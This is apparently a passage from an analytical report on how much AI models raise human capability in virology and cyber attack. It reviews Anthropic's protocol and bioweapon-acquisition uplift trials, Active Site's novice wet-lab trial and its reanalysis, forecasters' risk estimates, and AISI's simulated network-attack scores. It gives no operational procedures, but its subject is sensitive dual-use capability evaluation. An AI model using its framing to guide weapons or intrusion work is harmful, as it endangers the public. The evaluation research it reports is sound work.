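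SecureBio also considers the objection that asking a good troubleshooting question takes considerable expertise. It replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where she gets stuck. That seems right for problems she can see. But each question in the Virology Capabilities Test begins after an expert has noticed that something is wrong and picked out the relevant details. A beginner in the lab has to do both herself before a model can give her the kind of help the test measures.

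## One developer's uplift trials repeated on successive models

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could use several models at once, so the results don't show how much more a new model helps than an old one. Anthropic has come closest to testing that. It gave biologists the same task with five successive Claude models, released between February 2025 and April 2026, and published the results in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

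Few developers publish similar trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covers. Those six include OpenAI, although it had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

### The trials and their results

In Anthropic's first trial, in 2024, eight people did basic laboratory tasks, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude, which left little room for a model to improve the results. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about harder work.

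A later trial gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. They worked in groups of 8 to 10, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants who had Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than the internet-only control group and made far fewer critical errors. The score usually quoted for Claude Opus 4 is 2.53 times the control group's.

The table lists this trial and the later ones. Scores run from 0 to 1 except where the table gives failures, and the ratio is the relative uplift in score. Approximate control scores are the assisted score divided by the published ratio.

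| Model | Date of model | Task | Participants | Control | With model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Acquisition plan | Groups of 8 to 10 | – | – | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Virology protocol | PhD-level biologists | about 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Virology protocol | PhD-level biologists | about 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Virology protocol | 10 with, 11 without | about 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.97 |
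| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Virology protocol | 10 with, 6 without | – | 0.52 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Creative biology | 20 in total | – | – | about 2 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Virology protocol | 12 with, 6 without | about 11.6 failures | 4.3 failures | – |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Catastrophic scenario | 10 with | – | Graded in words | – |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Catastrophic scenario | Five teams of three | – | Graded in words | – |
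| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Chemical scenario | 7 with, 3 without | – | Graded in words | – |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | No human trial | – | – | – | – |

The same model can have quite different uplift ratios on different tasks. Opus 4's largest ratio was 2.53, but its ratio on the virology protocol was 1.82. Opus 4.5's lower largest ratio, 1.97, therefore does not show that uplift fell. Only the protocol trial tested enough models on one task to suggest the shape of a curve.

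### The virology protocol trial

Participants in this trial write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The virus is difficult to work with, but the method is already public. Participants have doctorates in biology or similar expertise, but no background in weapons or biodefence. Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme, which has 96 points and 18 critical checks. Failing any critical check would make the whole procedure fail.

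The score therefore gives partial credit. A protocol with no critical failures would come closest to end-to-end success, but it would still be only a written plan for laboratory work that even experts find hard. Participants use a version of the model without safeguards, so the results show roughly how much help someone could get from it if it didn't refuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives the three ratios in the table. Subtracting the control scores instead of dividing by them gives gains of about 10, 22 and 33 points out of 100. By that measure, uplift rose by nearly equal amounts from one model to the next, whereas the ratio rose sharply and then levelled off.

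The difference comes from the control groups. Opus 4.5's control group had four days, compared with two for Opus 4's, and scored higher, which lowered the ratio. The control scores for 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 also differ, so Anthropic evidently used different control groups for those two models.

These gains suggest that older models already gave substantial help with writing the protocol. Opus 4's gain was about two thirds the size of Opus 4.5's, and 3.7 Sonnet's was about 30%. But the scoring gave partial credit, and nobody produced a protocol that would have worked.

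The scores are less exact than they look. In its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed Opus 4.5's score from 0.668 in the earlier card to 0.61, and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining why. If the control score stayed the same, the gain for Opus 4.5 falls from 33 points to 27 and the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.80. That is slightly below the ratio for Opus 4, so the apparent rise between the two models disappears.

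Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview extends the series and focuses on critical failures. The table below uses the revised figure for Opus 4.5. The last column is calculated rather than observed, and shows how often a protocol would have no failures if all 18 checks were equally hard and independent.

| Model | Days allowed | Mean critical failures out of 18 | Calculated chance of no failures |
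|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 9.6 | 0.0001% |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 0.001% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | 0.7% |

The control group's mean is harder to establish because Anthropic shows it only in a chart. The jc-aiwiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* gives 11.6 failures, apparently read from that chart. Its figures are probably approximate, since it gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic gives 6.6.

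If the control group's mean of 11.6 failures is about right, people with Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 fewer failures than the control group, and people with Mythos Preview about 7 fewer. The older model therefore helped roughly two thirds as much as the newer one. The control group had only six people, though, and an error in its mean would change both differences.

### Why Opus 4.6 came out behind Opus 4.5

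People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people with the older Opus 4.5, but this is weak evidence that the newer model was less helpful, because only ten people used each model. If individual results varied around the group's mean with a standard deviation of 2.5 failures, two groups of ten using the same model would have averages at least one failure apart in more than a third of trials. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference exceeded three failures. The standard deviation of 2.5 is an assumption, but eighteen independent checks would produce one of about 2 even if everyone were equally skilled.

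One participant can also change the average noticeably. If someone who already knows similar viruses makes two critical errors where a typical participant would make eight, the mean for a group of ten falls by 0.6. Anthropic recruited different people for the two trials, and with groups this small, one could have been more experienced than the other by chance.

The Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day. Everyone had 16 hours to work, so the extra day probably mattered less than it sounds, but it gave people another chance to return to a problem rested. Anthropic cautions that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results.

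Other tests suggest that the two models were about equally useful. In a trial of creative biology, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also has models work alone on two long virology tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 0.85 and 0.91, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.90. If the two models were about equally capable, chance largely determined which one did better in the protocol trial.

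### Fewer failures but no complete protocol

With Mythos Preview, mean failures fell to 4.3, the lowest in the series, but still nobody produced a complete protocol. The best result had two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6. All but two participants had at least four.

The calculated chances in the table show why these facts are compatible. Going from 8.4 failures to 4.3 is roughly a halving, but because a protocol must pass 18 checks, the calculated chance of a flawless one rises only from 0.001% to 0.7%. That is a more than 500-fold increase, but even at 0.7%, a group of twelve would have only about one chance in twelve of including a success, so the trial would most likely record zero both times.

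The checks are unlikely to be equally hard, and a few difficult ones could keep completion at zero for longer. Suppose everyone fails the same four checks and passes the other fourteen. If successive models each solved one more of those four, mean failures would fall by one each time, from 4 to 0, with no sign of a sudden change. Completion would stay at zero until the last model, then jump to 100%.

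The Mythos Preview results are weak evidence of such bottlenecks. If the checks were equally hard and independent, about four of the twelve participants should have had fewer than four failures, but at most two did. A few checks that stopped nearly everyone would explain this, but chance alone would produce a result like it about one time in six. A count of how many participants failed each check would be much more informative than another average.

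Anthropic later tightened its own standard for a notable result, which fits this arithmetic. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it registered that either a ratio above 2 or a mean of fewer than 4.5 failures would count as an important signal. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the failure limit to 1.8. Under the equal-checks assumption, 4.5 failures correspond to a completion rate of about 0.6%, and 1.8 failures to 15%.

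The lower figure is therefore much closer to a point where some people would succeed. But Mythos Preview would have met the original standard, so anyone who looks only at whether each model met the standard used at the time would miss that change.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, with additional tools. Its five attempts had three to five failures each and averaged 4.0, slightly better than the average for people who used the model. People seem to have added little on average, although the best person had one fewer failure than the best solo attempt. A future jump in these results could therefore come from the model working alone, before people get any better at using it.

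### Catastrophic scenarios and expert ratings

The protocol trial tests whether a model helps people with something already published. Anthropic uses other tests to see whether a model helps people plan something new and much more destructive. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours each to write a detailed scenario. External experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They considered the results consistent with those from earlier models.

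Specialists did better when they worked with the model themselves, and consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. This resembles Esvelt's second stage, in which a model is useful mainly to someone who already knows the subject. Specialists can do much of this work without the model, so the feasibility of their scenarios doesn't show how much the model added.

Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 (no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning that the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

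These ratings are opinions, and there was no control group. The most useful comparison comes from experts who had also tested Opus 4.6. They noticed improvements, and two of them raised their feasibility scores for the same scenario. Having the same person judge both models on the same problem removes much of the variation between participants, but that person knows which model is newer and may expect it to be better.

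Anthropic later changed the tests for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a scenario trial with five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and somebody skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. A team of three with different skills is probably more capable than one biologist, so an improvement over the April trial wouldn't show how much the new model contributed.

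In the chemical scenario trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, clustered at a moderate level, but doesn't state the scores in its text. With three people in the control group, the size of even a large difference would be very uncertain.

The expert ratings for Mythos 5 are also mostly in words. Two biology experts considered it at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the chemical experts generally rated it at or near specialist level. A separate panel from Deloitte found it more capable than Mythos Preview. This suggests continued progress, but without a published median, it isn't clear whether the typical biology rating changed.

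Some reviewers of Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in areas they knew little about, although one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, however, users with more expertise got more out of the model. Both could be true if beginners get more relative uplift and experts get more absolute uplift.

The strongest result for Mythos 5 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Anthropic concludes that the model removed the advantage of specialist knowledge.

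That conclusion is plausible, but confirming it would take more teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the six teams finished in random order, non-specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time. Every team also had the model, so the trial couldn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Their average estimate of 72.5 days is about 36 times the two working days the teams used, but there was no control group to test it against.

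### Which comparisons hold up

The fairest comparison between two models is Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, because participants did the same protocol task with the same number of days and hours. But Anthropic gives the Opus 4.6 group the same mean, 6.6, in both cards, so it probably reused the earlier results. In that case it didn't randomly assign people between the two models, and the Mythos Preview participants may have been better biologists or more practised with AI.

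Comparing Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 is less reliable because the Opus 4.5 group had twice as many days. The comparison with 3.7 Sonnet relies mainly on that trial's own control group, whose size and conditions affect the uplift ratio. The planning, creative biology and scenario trials each measure something different, so their scores should not be plotted on the same curve as the protocol trial's.

If the series contains a jump, it is most likely between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mean failures fell by 2.3 in about two months, and both groups had the same time for the task. With the standard deviation assumed earlier, the 95% confidence interval for this fall is roughly 0 to 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group may also have done worse by chance, which would exaggerate the fall. Mythos Preview averaged only 1.3 fewer failures than Opus 4.5, and combining the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 groups gives a fall of 1.8, with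 an interval of about 0 to 3.7.

Even a real fall of that size could be consistent with a gradual rise, because Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a larger advance in general ability than most of its previous releases. The series is fairly good evidence that partial success on paper improved over several models, but it can't show whether the last improvement was a jump.

When nobody in a group of twelve succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, so the result gives almost no direct evidence about whether completion rates rise in steps or gradually. The participants were all trained biologists, so the results also can't show when a novice would begin to benefit.

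Anthropic decides which models to test, what counts as notable and what to publish. It has a commercial interest in finding that a model is safe to release, though it also markets itself as cautious and could benefit from taking the risks seriously. Deloitte provides some outside expertise, but Anthropic commissioned the work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for a week each, but Anthropic's cards don't include scores from those tests.

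Anthropic publishes results that look bad for its methods, including the decline with Opus 4.6 and its revised standard. But outsiders can't check the grading without the individual results. Anthropic could publish the number of failures per participant without revealing dangerous details. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to run larger human tests and to work with third parties on new evaluations and independent risk assessments.

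The tests listed for Mythos 5 no longer include the protocol trial. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran no trials or expert reviews with human participants because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5 in the relevant ways. Skipping these tests saves a lot of work, but testing models of intermediate ability would help distinguish a gradual rise from a step.

Automated scores can't reliably show whether ability changed from one model to the next, because they are already high and small differences in writing style can hide or imitate a change. On the two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87. Anthropic attributes the lower scores for Mythos 5 partly to shorter answers that left out steps that earn marks.

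Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten Mythos 5 on many of the shorter automated tests, but Mythos 5 did clearly better on a longer test of harmless protein design. Given 24 hours to produce 30 designs, Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

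## The laboratory trial of 2025 and its reanalysis

In Anthropic's protocol trials, trained biologists wrote instructions, but nobody had to carry them out. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public test of whether models help beginners do the laboratory work itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Models made no detectable difference to how many participants finished. A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks suggests that bad advice was part of the reason.

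### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to an internet-only group and 77 to a group that could also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so the model group had it for about the last quarter of the study.

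Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks, and three were "core" because together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The figures below come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's published summary.

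| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

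The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without. This is good evidence against a large jump. One of the models in the trial, o3, had already outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If expert-level written troubleshooting were enough to get most novices through the tasks, far more than 5% should have completed them. The top of the interval, 7 points, is also below the 10-point gain that Righetti proposed as a threshold for laboratory work, although he had a longer trial in mind.

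The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial lost much of its statistical power. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

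The result also depended on which people succeeded at which tasks. Multiplying the three core success rates, as if the tasks were independent, gives expected completion rates of 2.0% with models and 1.2% without. The actual rate was nearly three times as high with models and more than five times as high without, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks and because nobody could attempt the virus task before growing cells successfully. Completing the sequence therefore meant succeeding at both the DNA task and the virus task. In the model group, 12 people succeeded at the DNA task, 14 at the virus task and 4 at both. In the internet-only group, the numbers were 14, 9 and 5. The model group had more successes on the two tasks combined but fewer completions, and two more people succeeding at both would have put it ahead.

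Even the nine who finished did not achieve full end-to-end success. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The DNA task was also simpler than most real work of its kind.

### Further along, but not finished

Completion rates don't measure the progress of people who nearly finished, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead at 21 of the steps. Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and reports a lead at 16 of 17. Both figures look stronger than they are, because anyone who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three. More people in the model group started the tasks, and that lead would carry over to later steps even if the models gave no further help.

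Hong and colleagues also estimated, for each task, how much models raised the odds of reaching a more advanced step. The probability that the effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96%. Because their calculation assumes that a model multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step, it can't reveal a bottleneck where models stop helping. The DNA task may have had such a bottleneck. With models, 29% of participants got at least one of the two required products nearly right, compared with 24% without, but participants with models were slightly less likely to get both exactly right. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

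Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is above 1. If 18% of people can complete a task without a language model, that effect would raise the success rate to about 26%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 9%.

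They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison. But it uses every participant's results on five tasks, while the planned comparison depends on nine people. A modest gain like this fits a gradual rise or the early part of a steepening curve. The interval also includes no effect, which would fit a point below a step, but it makes a threefold gain on a typical task unlikely.

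The clearest benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet-only group. That difference is statistically significant by itself, but it is one of several comparisons. Saving days may matter more outside a trial, because people working alone often give up, while these participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for staying to the end.

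Growing cells is supposed to require tacit knowledge, because it involves sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. Assembling DNA includes much more work that can be done on a computer. So when Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that models would raise success at growing cells only from 53% to 58%, but success at assembling DNA from 59% to 86%. Instead, models helped most, if anything, with growing cells, and had no measurable effect on assembling DNA.

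This may be because, in the participants' chats, models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got the details wrong when people asked which components to use for assembling DNA. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

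Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier users of models did better in the UK AI Security Institute's studies. In this trial they did not clearly do better, at least at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

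### Wrong choices before the bench

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the DNA task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts to reconstruct what each participant with access to a model had done. They focused on two decisions that need no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right components from a set of 17, and then a suitable method for joining them. Anyone who got either decision wrong would fail, however well they worked afterwards.

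Hong and colleagues counted a participant's choice of components as correct if their request included the right ones. But many participants requested both right and wrong components, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded which components each participant used in their last attempt.

| Stage, out of 77 people with models | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
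| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | – | 29 |
| Produced both correct products | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right components succeeded (21%), which suggested that most people had the information they needed but lacked the skill to use it. In the recount, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%). Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never asked for materials, 31 went into their last attempt with the wrong components or method, and only 17 failed after choosing correctly.

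The 41% is an upper estimate of the share of novices who could do the hands-on part, because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful than the others. Scores on a reasoning test predicted who would succeed at growing cells, and the same ability could have helped people both to choose well and to work well. If none of the 31 who chose wrongly could have done the hands-on work, the rate among all 60 would be 20%.

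Counting only the last attempt may also push the figure up. Someone might choose the right components, make a mistake at the bench, wrongly blame the components and switch to others. The recount would class her as having chosen wrongly, although her first choice was right. Anyone who succeeded necessarily counts as having chosen correctly. With only 29 people, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 26% to 59%.

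Even so, bad advice could explain much of the missing uplift on this task. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. The uplift of 14 points would be as large as the one for growing cells, but the true figure is probably lower, for the reasons above.

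Showing that the models' advice caused the difference between the groups requires the same recount for the internet-only participants. They had to make the same choices without a model, and 14 of them succeeded. If about half of them also chose the wrong components, the models merely failed to improve on ordinary searching, but if far fewer did, the models' advice made people's choices worse.

The shape of uplift depends on which explanation is right. If manual skill was the limit, uplift could stay near zero through several more generations of models, but if wrong advice was the limit, uplift should grow as the advice improves. That growth could be quick, because one wrong component can make the task fail even when a person gets everything else right. The recount supports the view that wrong advice was the limit for part of the DNA task. Manual skill may still have mattered, since at least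 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed.

### Better answers from newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. They report that the newer models give more accurate advice, handle badly worded questions much better, and no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial.

The second finding may matter more for novices, whose questions are likely to be much worse than the expert-written ones in the Virology Capabilities Test. A model could therefore outperform most virologists on the test while often failing to help the people in Active Site's laboratory. If there is a step in uplift for novices, it may come when models can reliably answer novices' own questions, and that point would be hard to see from the test scores alone.

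However, the comparison was between models, and nobody acted on the answers, so it doesn't show that better advice leads to greater uplift. A person still has to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out. Participants in the trial had become more doubtful of their models by the end, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study often did worse than the models they were using.

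The other tasks would also limit the gain. Suppose perfect advice on these two choices had raised the number of people who assembled the DNA correctly from 12 to 25, and a third of them had gone on to finish the other core tasks, as 4 of the 12 did. About 8 of 77 people would then have completed the sequence, or 11%, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Doubling success at one hard task would therefore have produced an uplift of about 4 percentage points, which would usually not be detected in another trial of the same size. Newer models could raise completion above 11%, because they may also give better help with producing the virus or working out why an attempt failed.

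### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, with an older model and a different result. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. All ten tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, a task that takes about three days.

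| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed on first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The 40-point uplift is very different from Active Site's result, but it is weak evidence because each group had only five people. If o1 had made no difference, the model group would still have had at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time by chance. When people who had failed tried again, one more succeeded in each group. That brings the totals to four with the model and two with only the internet, which is still a 40-point gap. However, the paper gives the internet-only total as three, which would narrow the gap to 20 points.

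An expert also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting another way to question the model. This would tend to hide uplift, because the internet-only group got expert help too. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to show a difference between the groups. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, so that participants have to diagnose problems.

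Most of the failures came on day two, which an overall completion rate does not show. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials like this should focus on how help works at each stage, because people vary too much for small groups to give significant results. The SecureBio and RAND recount shows the value of both stage-by-stage records and Active Site's larger number of participants, since nobody could have learned much from a similar breakdown of five people.

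The pilot includes one small observation about progress between models. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and interpret video, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, and the newer model's advice was better, but its answers were so long that the time volunteers spent finding what they needed offset some of the benefit.

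### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with the actual results.

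| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they expected so many novices to succeed without a model. Like the weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they may have forgotten how much they once had to learn. They expected only slightly more uplift than the superforecasters did, with 10 points between their two medians compared with 8. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are uncertain.

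Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and half of the forecasts lay between 0.005% and 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The change was small given that the result surprised most of them, perhaps because much of the risk they had in mind did not depend on novices using chatbots.

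The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a fivefold relative uplift, the median risk estimate slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

One possible reason that a fivefold gain in success only doubles the forecast risk is that novices account for just part of it. If they account for a third of the original 0.3%, and their contribution rises in proportion to their success rate while the risk from accidents and trained attackers stays the same, a fivefold gain brings the total to 0.2% + 0.5%, or 0.7%. A tenfold gain brings it to 1.2%, and both figures are close to the forecasters' medians. Parry and colleagues do not claim that anyone reasoned like this, but the medians do lie almost on a straight line, with every 10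 percentage points of novice success adding about 0.2 points of risk. On that view, risk rises steadily with novice success, so a sudden jump in what novices can do would bring a sudden jump in risk.

These answers describe what forecasters would believe after seeing such a result, not what the uplift would cause. A model that enabled a quarter of novices to complete the core tasks would probably also help experts more and give more help with planning an attack. The forecasters may have included that extra help in their answers.

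Few of them expected uplift on that scale soon. After learning the 2025 results, their median forecast for the model group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030, a gradual rise. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their recount. In the calculation above, correct advice on two choices in a single task was enough to bring completion to 11%, and 2026 models already give better advice on such choices. The 2030 forecast could therefore be too low, although the calculation uses the optimistic 41%.

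Repeating the trial would do more to settle the question than another round of forecasts. Active Site says it is committed to doing so, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. METR recommends a trial about every six months, and notes that four new frontier models came out during this one. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare, but METR says most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy.

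Active Site let people switch freely between models, which is realistic but makes it impossible to tell how much each one helped. A new trial could test directly whether uplift arrives in steps or grows gradually by assigning some novices to a model from 2024, some to one from 2025 and some to the newest, with an internet-only group in the same laboratory at the same time. Each group would need many more than 77 people for the trial to detect anything smaller than a very large jump in completion. Recording every choice and failed attempt, as the recount did from notebooks, would show sooner whether each generation of models gets people further.

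## A simulated network attack scored by stages and by completion

Too few novices finished Active Site's core laboratory tasks for the completion rates to show gradual progress from one model to the next. Cyber tests are much cheaper to repeat, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a series of models through the same simulated network attack, recording how many steps each one completes and how often it finishes. The models work alone, so the results measure their own skill rather than how much they help a person.

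### Two scores from the same attempts

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from gaining a first foothold to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

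| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | no more than 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 11 | none |
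| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models, not named | by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

AISI shows many of its averages only on charts. The figure for Opus 4.5 is an estimate based on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts that model level with GLM-5.2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's Codex models also never finished the attack, though GPT-4o and 3.7 Sonnet had a tenth of the usual budget per attempt.

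The average number of steps completed rose fairly evenly, from about 11 for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first Mythos Preview. Neither Opus model completed the whole attack, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3 in 10 attempts. Counting only completions would therefore show no progress between the two Opus models, and then a jump.

The two scores are linked, because every finished attempt adds 32 steps to the total. Mythos Preview's ten attempts came to about 220 steps, 96 of them from the three that finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gain in the average came from a few attempts that got past the middle of the attack and then finished it.

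This looks like the work of a few hard steps. If all 32 were equally hard and independent, with a chance *p* of passing each, and an attempt ended at the first step the model couldn't pass, then

average steps = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

An average of 16 requires a *p* of about 0.953, which implies finishing 22% of attempts. An average of 17 implies 25%, and an average of 22 implies 46%. Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and the first Mythos Preview all finished less often than their averages imply. Chance could explain any one of these shortfalls, but together they suggest that something in the second half stops many attempts. AISI cautions that it can't tell from the averages whether a stalled model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going. A count of where each attempt ended would help locate any hard steps.

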